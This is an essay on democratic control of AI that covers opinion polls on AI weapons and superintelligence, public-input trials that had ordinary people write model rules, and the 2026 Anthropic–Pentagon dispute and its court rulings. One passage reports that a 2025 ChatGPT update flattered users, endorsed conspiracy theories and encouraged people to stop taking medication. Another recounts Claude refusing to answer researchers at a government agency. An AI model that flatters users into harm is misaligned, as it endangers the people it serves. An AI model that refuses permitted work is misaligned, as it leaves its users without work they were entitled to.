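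A rival's actions are a good reason to change one's mind, so this second effect is more than a quirk of phrasing. Because of it, a poll taken before a referendum in State A might predict the result poorly. A's government would spend the campaign telling voters what State C was building, and most voters could not check these claims.

### Who should set the limits

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI, had the firm Bryson Gillette survey 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. National regulators came second, independent scientific organisations third, and the companies that build the technology fourth. Respondents who knew least about what AI can do put the companies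 first.

Morning Consult asked whom people trust on decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22 percent, the military and AI companies had 14 percent each, and a quarter of respondents were not sure. Many Americans seem to want somebody outside the companies in charge but do not agree on who. The top choice is also closer to Dahl's guardianship than to democratic control, because voters do not elect such a board.

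In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and pollsters asked which side should prevail. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist, and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) describes a survey of registered voters.

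| Poll | Sample | Company may set limits | Military or government prevails | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 1,976 adults, 25 February | 53% | 29% | |
| YouGov | Adults, 6–9 March | 44% | 25% | |
| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, 8–12 March | 42% | 17% | 23% want a compromise |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2,200 adults, 6–8 March | Not offered | 12% would force the company to allow the uses | 41% would negotiate, 16% would ban the company, 31% not sure |

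In the three polls that asked people to choose between the company and the military, more sided with the company. The campaign group Demand Progress (2026) published a similar result from a poll of 1,251 likely voters, in which 53 percent said the government should not be able to compel unrestricted military access. But the size of the company's lead depended on the other options offered, and many respondents chose negotiation or compromise when they could.

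Americans of both parties want a human to make the final decision, but they disagree about whether a company may insist on it. In the YouGov poll, Democrats backed the companies' right to restrict military use by 64 percent to 10, while Republicans favoured the military by 47 percent to 24. In February, 56 percent of Americans told Morning Consult that they had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

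These questions mostly made people choose between a company and the military, which left out the legislature. In Change Research's survey, respondents who picked "something else" often called for oversight by Congress.

### Superintelligence and public consent

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the most frequently cited poll on superintelligence. The poll defined superhuman AI as a system that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. It found that 64 percent of respondents opposed developing such systems at least until they are proven safe and controllable, including 30 percent who would never allow it and 34 percent who would allow it once it was shown to be safe.

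Respondents first read a description that mentioned arguments on both sides. They also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some respondents. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the institute published the results together with the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which it had organised and which makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting a ban.

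But the 64 percent were answering a question about safety that did not mention consent, so someone who would leave the matter entirely to scientists could give the same answer as someone who wants a referendum. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, went further in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible", but the other 95 percent include people who were unsure and the roughly one in ten adults who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes.

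Nearly all of these polls are American. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI, runs international surveys called Global Dialogues. The first round centred on people's fears, dreams and hopes, according to its *Global Dialogues on AI* (2025). *AI + Democracy* (Siddarth, 2025) describes later results from 70 countries on relationships between people and AI, in which 43 percent would use AI for emotional support. Views varied widely between countries, and religious people were much more opposed. These surveys offer little evidence about views on weapons, but the variation between countries is a reason not to treat American polls as world opinion.

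### Would voters forbid a nuclear strike?

Most survey questions about AI weapons concern principles. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, the political scientists Sagan and Valentino instead presented Americans with a hypothetical war and asked them to choose whom to kill. They wanted to know whether the public had come to regard using nuclear weapons and killing civilians as forbidden.

In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story (Stanford News, 2017). In the story, Iran had attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress had declared war. The president could either send troops on to Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the Iranian city of Mashhad, deliberately killing civilians to shock Iran's government into unconditional surrender.

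The researchers kept the number of American deaths constant and varied the strike. Some people read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, others about one that would kill two million, and others about a conventional strike that would kill 100,000. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 67 percent preferred the conventional strike to the invasion, and 55.6 percent preferred the smaller nuclear strike. Only the strike that would kill two million was less popular than the invasion.

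According to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, at least 59 percent of people also said they would support the president if he ordered the strike, whichever version they had read. Approval hardly changed between the smaller nuclear strike, which would kill five civilians for every soldier saved, and the larger one, which would kill 100.

This is a problem for anyone who expects voters to restrain the use of weapons. Kant thought voters would be cautious about war because they would suffer its effects. In this scenario, the same self-interest gives them a reason to support using the bomb, which saves their own soldiers and kills foreigners who have no vote. An autonomous weapon can give voters a similar reason on a smaller scale, if it keeps their own troops out of danger and its mistakes kill people across the border.

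Self-interest does not fully explain support for the strike. In another version of the survey, the alternative to the strike was a peace deal that left Ayatollah Khamenei in place as a spiritual leader. More than 40 percent of respondents still chose to kill 100,000 Iranians. War on the Rocks suggests that they wanted revenge.

Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes the researchers' conclusion that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use. But more respondents approved of a strike than preferred one, which suggests that it matters when the public is asked. These answers imply that Americans would have voted against killing two million people if asked beforehand, but that a majority would still have approved afterwards if a president had ordered the strike without asking. On this evidence, prior authorisation restrains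 a leader more than accountability afterwards.

### From an invented war to a real one

People might not vote the way they answered. Respondents chose between two options that the researchers had written, with the number of deaths on each side given in advance. A real electorate would argue about whether the strike would work and whether the invasion was necessary, and would hear from generals, lawyers and foreign governments. Respondents' answers also could not cause any deaths. It is hard to guess whether the answers overstate or understate support for the strike, because people might shrink from it if their votes could cause it, or they might be angrier in a real war, with thousands of their own soldiers already dead.

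The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviewed American polls from that day to the end of April. Presidents have often gained support at the start of a war, but this time the public did not rally. Support for the war started at about 40 to 50 percent and had fallen to 31 percent in one poll by 20 April.

Between 60 and 78 percent of Americans opposed sending ground troops to Iran, depending on the poll. In mid-March, 66 percent preferred to end American involvement quickly, even without achieving every goal. When President Trump threatened on social media that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not make an agreement, 75 percent reacted negatively. In March, only 27 percent trusted him to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the United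 States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone*.

None of this refutes the experiment, because Ramsay and Gallagher report no question about using a nuclear weapon and the two wars began differently. In the invented war, Iran struck first, Congress had declared war and 20,000 American lives were at stake. In the real one, the United States attacked without a vote in Congress, and 59 percent denied that Iran had posed an imminent military threat. Still, opinion on the real war shows that the experiment's starting point matters, because many people reject both the invasion and the bombing when they can question whether to fight at all.

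### Why a poll is not a mandate

The Future of Life Institute called its findings "a clear mandate" for policymakers to advance cautiously. Leaders of the nuclear freeze campaign had described their 1982 advisory votes in much the same way. But a mandate needs specific terms, and poll answers rarely provide them.

Suppose a poll in A repeated the American result, with 79 percent saying that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. A's air force still would not know whether shooting at an uncrewed missile counts as lethal force, or whether an officer who only monitors the system and can stop it has made the final decision. The question also omits the rule's drawbacks. In A, requiring human approval for every launch might let some missiles through, and a voter who knew that might answer differently.

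People answering a poll usually have no time to deliberate. In a survey about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, tried to correct for this by showing respondents arguments from both sides. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, and between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments for it convincing. Many people evidently found both sides convincing, and a single quick question would not have revealed this ambivalence.

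A poll also gives its respondents no responsibility. They don't have to defend their answers to anyone, and no one chose them to speak for the country. They can also differ from the people who would vote in a referendum, since about 35 percent of the adults in the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll had not voted in 2024. That difference can also be an advantage, because a good sample includes people whose views an election misses.

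Above all, a poll does not bind the people who hold power. Siddarth, head of the Collective Intelligence Project, says that public input helps reveal where values differ but does little to constrain power, because participants often have no leverage. A's defence ministry could ignore a poll it disliked, or commission another with friendlier wording. The Swiss government, by contrast, was bound by the result when voters refused to pay for the Gripen fighters.

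## Trials in which members of the public wrote rules for AI systems

Since 2023, some AI developers have gone further than polling and asked members of the public to help write a model's rules. These trials give some evidence about whether people without technical training can write rules that a developer can use, and they also show how much power developers have been willing to hand over.

### Collective Constitutional AI

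In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic already trained its Claude models on its own constitution, which drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The company's training method, Constitutional AI, made the trial feasible. The developer writes principles in ordinary English, an AI model uses them to judge which of two answers is better, and those judgments guide the training. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that written principles let people both influence and understand a model's rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts this with an older method in which paid workers rate a model's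 answers, and the ratings reveal little to the public about the values behind them.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults for the trial described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The sample roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region, but the company could not track race. The organisers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The trial therefore excluded people who had not followed the subject but whom AI might still affect.

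Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements they considered irrelevant. They removed as irrelevant a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so, but this also meant that the public did not get to decide whether it should.

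To choose among the 275, software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports elsewhere.) Each statement then received a score:

score = (share of the first group that agrees) × (share of the second group that agrees)

The researchers took statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that 86 percent of each group supported would pass, with a score of 0.74. A statement that 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one supported would score 0.475 and fail, even though 79 percent of all participants supported it.

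*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than simple majority rule, since either group can block a statement the other likes. But it protects only minorities that are large and distinctive enough for the software to treat as a group. A rule that harmed 5 percent of each group would still score 0.90 and pass easily if everyone else agreed with it.

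The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

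The two models scored almost the same on a test of language understanding (72.3 percent for the public model and 72.4 for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful.

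The model trained on the public's rules matched American political opinion slightly less closely than the standard model did, across the spectrum from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give political opinions. Participants had asked for an impartial model, so a developer who trained one to imitate public opinion would not have given them what they wanted.

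Both models are long out of date. The public constitution did not replace Anthropic's, though Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause from the public version to train a model it released. Still, the trial showed that a thousand ordinary people could write principles that a developer could train a model on without making it noticeably less capable.

### OpenAI's grants and collective alignment

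In 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. It gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to decide how AI should behave. OpenAI did not commit to adopting the results.

OpenAI then ran its own research, and in February 2025 it reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) described a complete exercise, from collecting people's judgments to changing the Model Spec, the company's model specification. This exercise had roughly 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, about a third in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

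Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts selected by OpenAI, each with four possible answers. They ranked the answers, gave their reasons, and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. Unlike the Americans in 2023, they did not write or vote on general rules, and OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could compare its rules with the participants' preferences.

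People agreed with this automated ranker about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, as seems likely, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training used data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Spec's wording.

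OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. A researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and an AI model separately suggested changes and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with the participants. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want the model to infer suicidal intent from indirect hints, but the automated method missed this. Staff then reviewed the proposals against the company's safety policy and product plans. Participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood their views.

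OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI revised its guidelines on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, the changes it did not adopt concerned tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI alone decided which of the public's preferences were too risky to follow, though it had some reason for caution. Participants judged single conversations and did not consider what might happen if a permissive rule let someone manipulate voters on a large scale.

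More recent projects have concentrated on gathering judgments. *Community Alignment*, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), contains 233,319 comparisons that people in five countries made between answers. OpenAI has released CoVal, a dataset that includes grading criteria drawn from participants' responses, and describes it as a tool for understanding disagreement. Developers can train models on such data, but the people who supplied it did not decide any rules. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment.

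### How much power the participants had

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework is a ladder that runs from consultation on the first rung to binding decisions from the third rung up. They say Collective Constitutional AI arguably moved Anthropic from deciding alone to the first rung. They place Meta's Community Forums, where selected members of the public advised the company on AI, on the same rung. The other placements in the table follow from their definitions.

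| Exercise | Who set the questions | Who decided what to adopt | Was the result binding? | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | The organisers set the task, participants proposed rules | Researchers for the test model, Anthropic for its products | No | First |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | OpenAI and the teams it funded | OpenAI | No | First at most |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | No | First |
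| Meta's Community Forums | Meta | Meta | No | First |

The two main trials differ in a way that the ladder does not show. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 trial had more control over the agenda because they could propose rules that nobody at the company had thought of. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 trial could only respond to the company's prompts, but their answers led to changes in the document that governs its products.

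Anthropic could have reached the second rung fairly easily. According to Ovadya and colleagues, it would have needed to set criteria beforehand for merging, rewording and accepting or rejecting the public's statements. Committing to adopt the result would have taken it to the third rung. Companies have made such binding commitments elsewhere. Meta's court-like Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it on the fourth rung. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board's advice on general policy does not bind the company.

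The value of a binding result depends on the process behind it, so the framework's criteria also include whether participants are representative, informed and able to deliberate, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the process. Both trials did poorly on deliberation. Participants in 2023 cast a few dozen quick votes each, and those in 2025 ranked answers without weighing one principle against another. State A would need a slower process than either trial before it let the public's wording determine when an interceptor may fire.

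### Weapons and the limits of a chatbot's rules

Neither Huang and colleagues' account of the 2023 trial nor OpenAI's account of the 2025 one mentions asking the public about weapons, such as whether the company's models should help select targets or whether software may fire without approval. Anthropic wanted rules for a chatbot, and OpenAI chose prompts about how a chatbot should answer, though some participants may have raised the subject of weapons themselves.

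One principle in the public constitution resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. It requires the model to prefer the response least likely to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. State A's air-defence software could not follow this principle when a radar track might be either a bomber or an airliner, because people could die whether or not the system fires. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants what to do when principles conflict, and left such trade-offs to the model. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but rules on the use of force are mostly about trade-offs.

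OpenAI's procedure would also have made rules on weapons harder for the public to change. The Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt the public's changes to higher-ranked instructions. Rules against helping people build weapons presumably rank near the top. There are good reasons to make such rules hard to change, but this gives the public the least influence over rules where a mistake could kill the most people.

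### Choices that come before the rules

A company that asks the public how its model should behave has already decided to build it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the decisions in which affected people could have a say. The first is whether to build a system for a given purpose. The later ones cover the training data and its labels, the model's architecture, its training objective, its fine-tuning, whether to deploy it, and adjustments while it is in use. Both Collective Constitutional AI and collective alignment dealt mainly with fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an already trained model.

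The public could answer the first question with a yes or no. Bachmann and colleagues are more interested in conditional approval, in which people decide beforehand what a finished system must achieve. Suppose five members of a citizens' assembly in A each name the highest error rate they would accept when the system identifies airliners, and they choose 0, 1, 2, 5 and 100 errors per million radar tracks. The average is 21.6, but the assembly could adopt the median, 2. If the last member had said 1,000 to pull the result upwards, the average would have risen to 201.6 and the median would have stayed at 2. After testing, people might need to decide again, on whether the system had met the standard.

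Bachmann and colleagues would require separate approval for each new use. This matters for weapons because militaries can adopt software built for another purpose. If A's voters had approved an AI model for sorting satellite images of farmland, that approval would not cover using it to find targets.

They also offer a way to check whether public input makes any difference. They describe an AI system as a function

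f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where X is the request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n people, and Y is the output. A system for which f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) always equals f(X) treats everybody equally, but only because it ignores them all. A better test compares the output with and without the public's input and asks which one people prefer. Huang and colleagues came close to this by training two models. But they hired other raters to compare the models, and did not report asking the people who had written the rules which model they preferred.

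Bachmann and colleagues did theoretical work and did not run a trial. They accept that most people would need time and expert help to form a view on a subject such as a model's architecture, or would need organisations to represent them. They consider everyone affected by a system to have a stake in it, and suggest giving some people's preferences more weight at certain stages. They would let a democratic body decide how much weight to give each person's preferences, but someone would first have to choose that body's members, which raises the boundary problem again.

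### Legitimacy without accountability

Critics worry that consultation makes a company look as if it has the public's permission when it does not. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Gilad Abiri argues that corporate procedures can make private power less arbitrary but cannot authorise it. His main example is Meta's Oversight Board, which can help justify how Meta moderates posts but not the extent of Meta's power over public speech. He has a similar objection to the constitutions that AI companies write for their models.

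Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful, and one of these trials could create that belief without changing who holds the power. Participants could not reverse a decision or remove whoever made it, but someone who hears that a thousand citizens helped write a chatbot's rules may assume the company has to follow them. Abiri would instead put important rules under institutions whose authority people already recognise, and guarantee impartial review when someone challenges a decision.

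Ovadya and colleagues reply that the early trials were imperfect first steps, from which organisations learn how to share power. They argue that taking on too much at once can backfire, and that comparing a company with its own past practice is often more useful than comparing it with an ideal. They hope their ladder will expose companies that claim to be more democratic than they are. They also think democratic control over AI can't come from governments alone, because governments act too slowly and may themselves be undemocratic. Ovadya and colleagues have some stake in this debate, since Ovadya works for a foundation that promotes democratic processes for AI and two of the others worked at Meta.

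If these trials were first steps, later ones should have given the public more power. The record from 2023 to 2025 is mixed. OpenAI included people from far more countries and changed a document it actually uses, but its participants had less say over the agenda, and neither company bound itself to the result. The argument that these were first steps is also weaker for weapons than for chatbots. A state that buys an air-defence system already has a parliament with the authority to set rules for it, so a company's citizen panel could at most give the parliament evidence.

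### Reports from people after deployment

A binding vote on a model's rules would still leave people with no way to object once the model was in use. Bachmann and colleagues' map does not cover monitoring after deployment. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026), which updates a 2025 proposal, Dai, Raji and colleagues call such monitoring a missing piece of "democratic" AI. They argue that people consent to a government continually and must be able to withdraw that consent as well as give it.

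Dai and colleagues propose that people who think an AI system has harmed them report what happened to an organisation that would look for patterns in the reports and act on those it found. For example, the American database of vaccine side effects helped researchers establish that a heart inflammation some doctors had noticed after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men. By contrast, the American consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Customers get an answer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from patterns in the complaints.

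AI companies have so far relied on less organized feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT, and users complained online that it was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began. Dai and colleagues suspect that it acted partly because users could easily illustrate the problem in posts that spread widely. Reports of users developing spiritual delusions over several weeks did not bring a comparable response, though that problem was also harder to fix.

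A developer that collects the reports itself can correct its system quickly but may ignore bad news. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but it knows less about the system and cannot change it. Dai and colleagues add that some people are more likely to report harm than others, so the number of reports does not directly show how common a problem is.

This is harder with weapons, because State A could not wait for a pattern of destroyed airliners, and the people its system killed could not file a report. Reports of near misses would be more useful. Aviation already has a confidential system for reporting safety problems, and A could let airline pilots report each time its radar appeared to treat them as a threat. Villagers in B could report falling debris, if A agreed to accept complaints from people who cannot vote in its elections. But A's government might classify the reports,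 since State C could use them to work out where the radars were and what caused them to make errors.

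## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who sets the limits

The companies in those trials chose how much say to give the public over a chatbot's rules. In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, argued over the limits on military AI without consulting the public. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for two purposes, while the Pentagon insisted that it be free to use them for anything lawful. Both sides appealed to democracy, so the dispute is a useful test of who can claim a mandate.

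### From a contract to a ban

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. These terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

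These limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it probably would not have known if an officer had broken them. It also could not change a model or switch it off after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

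Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, published on 26 February, the company's chief executive accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence. But he wrote that current AI was not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. Better models and oversight could resolve that objection. On surveillance, the company argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a gap only a legislature can close.

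Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If he was right, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could rule out these uses. But his wording left some room for a weapon that picks its own targets while an officer watches, since that involves a human even if nobody approves each shot.

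Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to the country, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national security requires.

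Amodei refused, saying that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

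OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message. Anthropic later published his apology. Under Hegseth's January order, any developer that signs a new contract should have to accept the clause on lawful use. It might still add technical safeguards, but it could hardly forbid a lawful use outright. The rival deals therefore leave the final decision on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, unless a software safeguard blocks something that the contract allows.

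### Two laws and two verdicts

A supply-chain designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Congress created this power in 2010 because it feared that adversaries could sabotage those systems. Hegseth relied on that law and a similar one from 2018, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
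| Law at issue | Defence procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the ban | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |

Lin (2026) issued an injunction on 26 March that restored the situation of a month earlier but left the Pentagon free to change supplier. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her reasoning that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

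By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models it had already delivered, and had conceded procedural errors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no hearing beforehand. Hegseth also had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

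The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the government from the start. When it declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. The majority considered a model that might refuse to cooperate during an operation enough of a risk, whatever its developer intended. The dissenting judge thought that this law required malicious intent too.

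The two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same incidents. The majority in Washington relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a military operation would breach its terms. According to the California court, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The complaint about the operation came from a remark by one unnamed executive, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

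Anthropic's defeat matters more to contractors than its victory, because the government had to win only once to put companies that build on Claude at legal risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the request was still pending late that month.

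The dispute has widened. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development. His claim goes well beyond the two refusals in the court record.

Neither court decided who should set the limits on AI weapons or what counts as a lawful use. The ruling for Anthropic protects a company from certain punishments for speaking out, and the ruling for the Pentagon lets it exclude a supplier it considers unreliable.

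### What an election authorises

In principle, American voters control weapons through a chain of delegation. They elect a president and a Congress. Congress passes laws and budgets, and the president appoints a defense secretary with the Senate's consent. The secretary sets policy, commanders give orders within it, and an operator or software acts. At each step, those who delegate power must be able to instruct those who receive it, see what they did with it, and remove them.

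Voters' instructions are vague. Americans elected Trump in November 2024, 14 months before Hegseth's order on lawful use, and they did not vote on autonomous weapons. An elected president doesn't need a separate vote for each decision, since no government could function that way. But an election settles only two terms of a mandate, who holds the office and for how long, and the law has to set the rest.

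American law places few limits on autonomous weapons. The main ones are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The law of armed conflict also applies, but it sets no limit on how often software may mistake an airliner for a bomber. Where Congress has not legislated, "all lawful uses" comes close to meaning whatever the secretary permits. Surveillance raises a related problem, because the laws about individual records were written when no agency could read and combine all those records.

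Secrecy makes it hard to see what officials have done. The public learned about the negotiations from leaks to reporters, and then from emails and draft contracts that came out in court. Anthropic saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued. The 2010 law requires the secretary to find that no milder measure would do, and to explain the designation to committees in Congress. Hegseth wrote to the committees, but his letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered. Congress had set conditions on the power it delegated, but it received too little information to judge whether he had met them.

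Voters can remove officials only slowly and indirectly. They cannot dismiss a defense secretary, and Trump cannot run for a third term, so they can punish only his party. They elected a Democratic Congress in November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, plans more public testimony from senior officials and a revived investigations subcommittee. His topics include the Pentagon's contracts with private companies. These plans could restore some accountability, but no sooner than ten months after the events.

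### Three claims to decide

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people alone would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The argument behind this is serious, because voters cannot remove Amodei the way they can remove a governing party. A military also buys software from many companies, and if each could forbid lawful uses, defence policy would depend on terms that no legislature had approved.

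In a more specific allegation, Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No officer could defend a city against missiles on those terms. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the company says operational decisions belong to the military.

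The weakest part of the administration's case is its claim to be bound by law. One court found that it had violated the Constitution in this dispute, although another upheld its designation of Anthropic under a different statute. A government's right to decide how its forces fight also does not automatically entitle it to a particular company's help. According to an article in Lawfare, the government could cancel contracts, decline to renew them or, in an extreme case, seek to bar the company through the normal procedure.

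Anthropic claimed a right to decide what it would sell, which is more modest than a right to govern the military, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An engineer who expects a bridge to collapse should not certify it just because the mayor won an election. Anthropic had trained and tested the model, so it had good reason to speak about its reliability.

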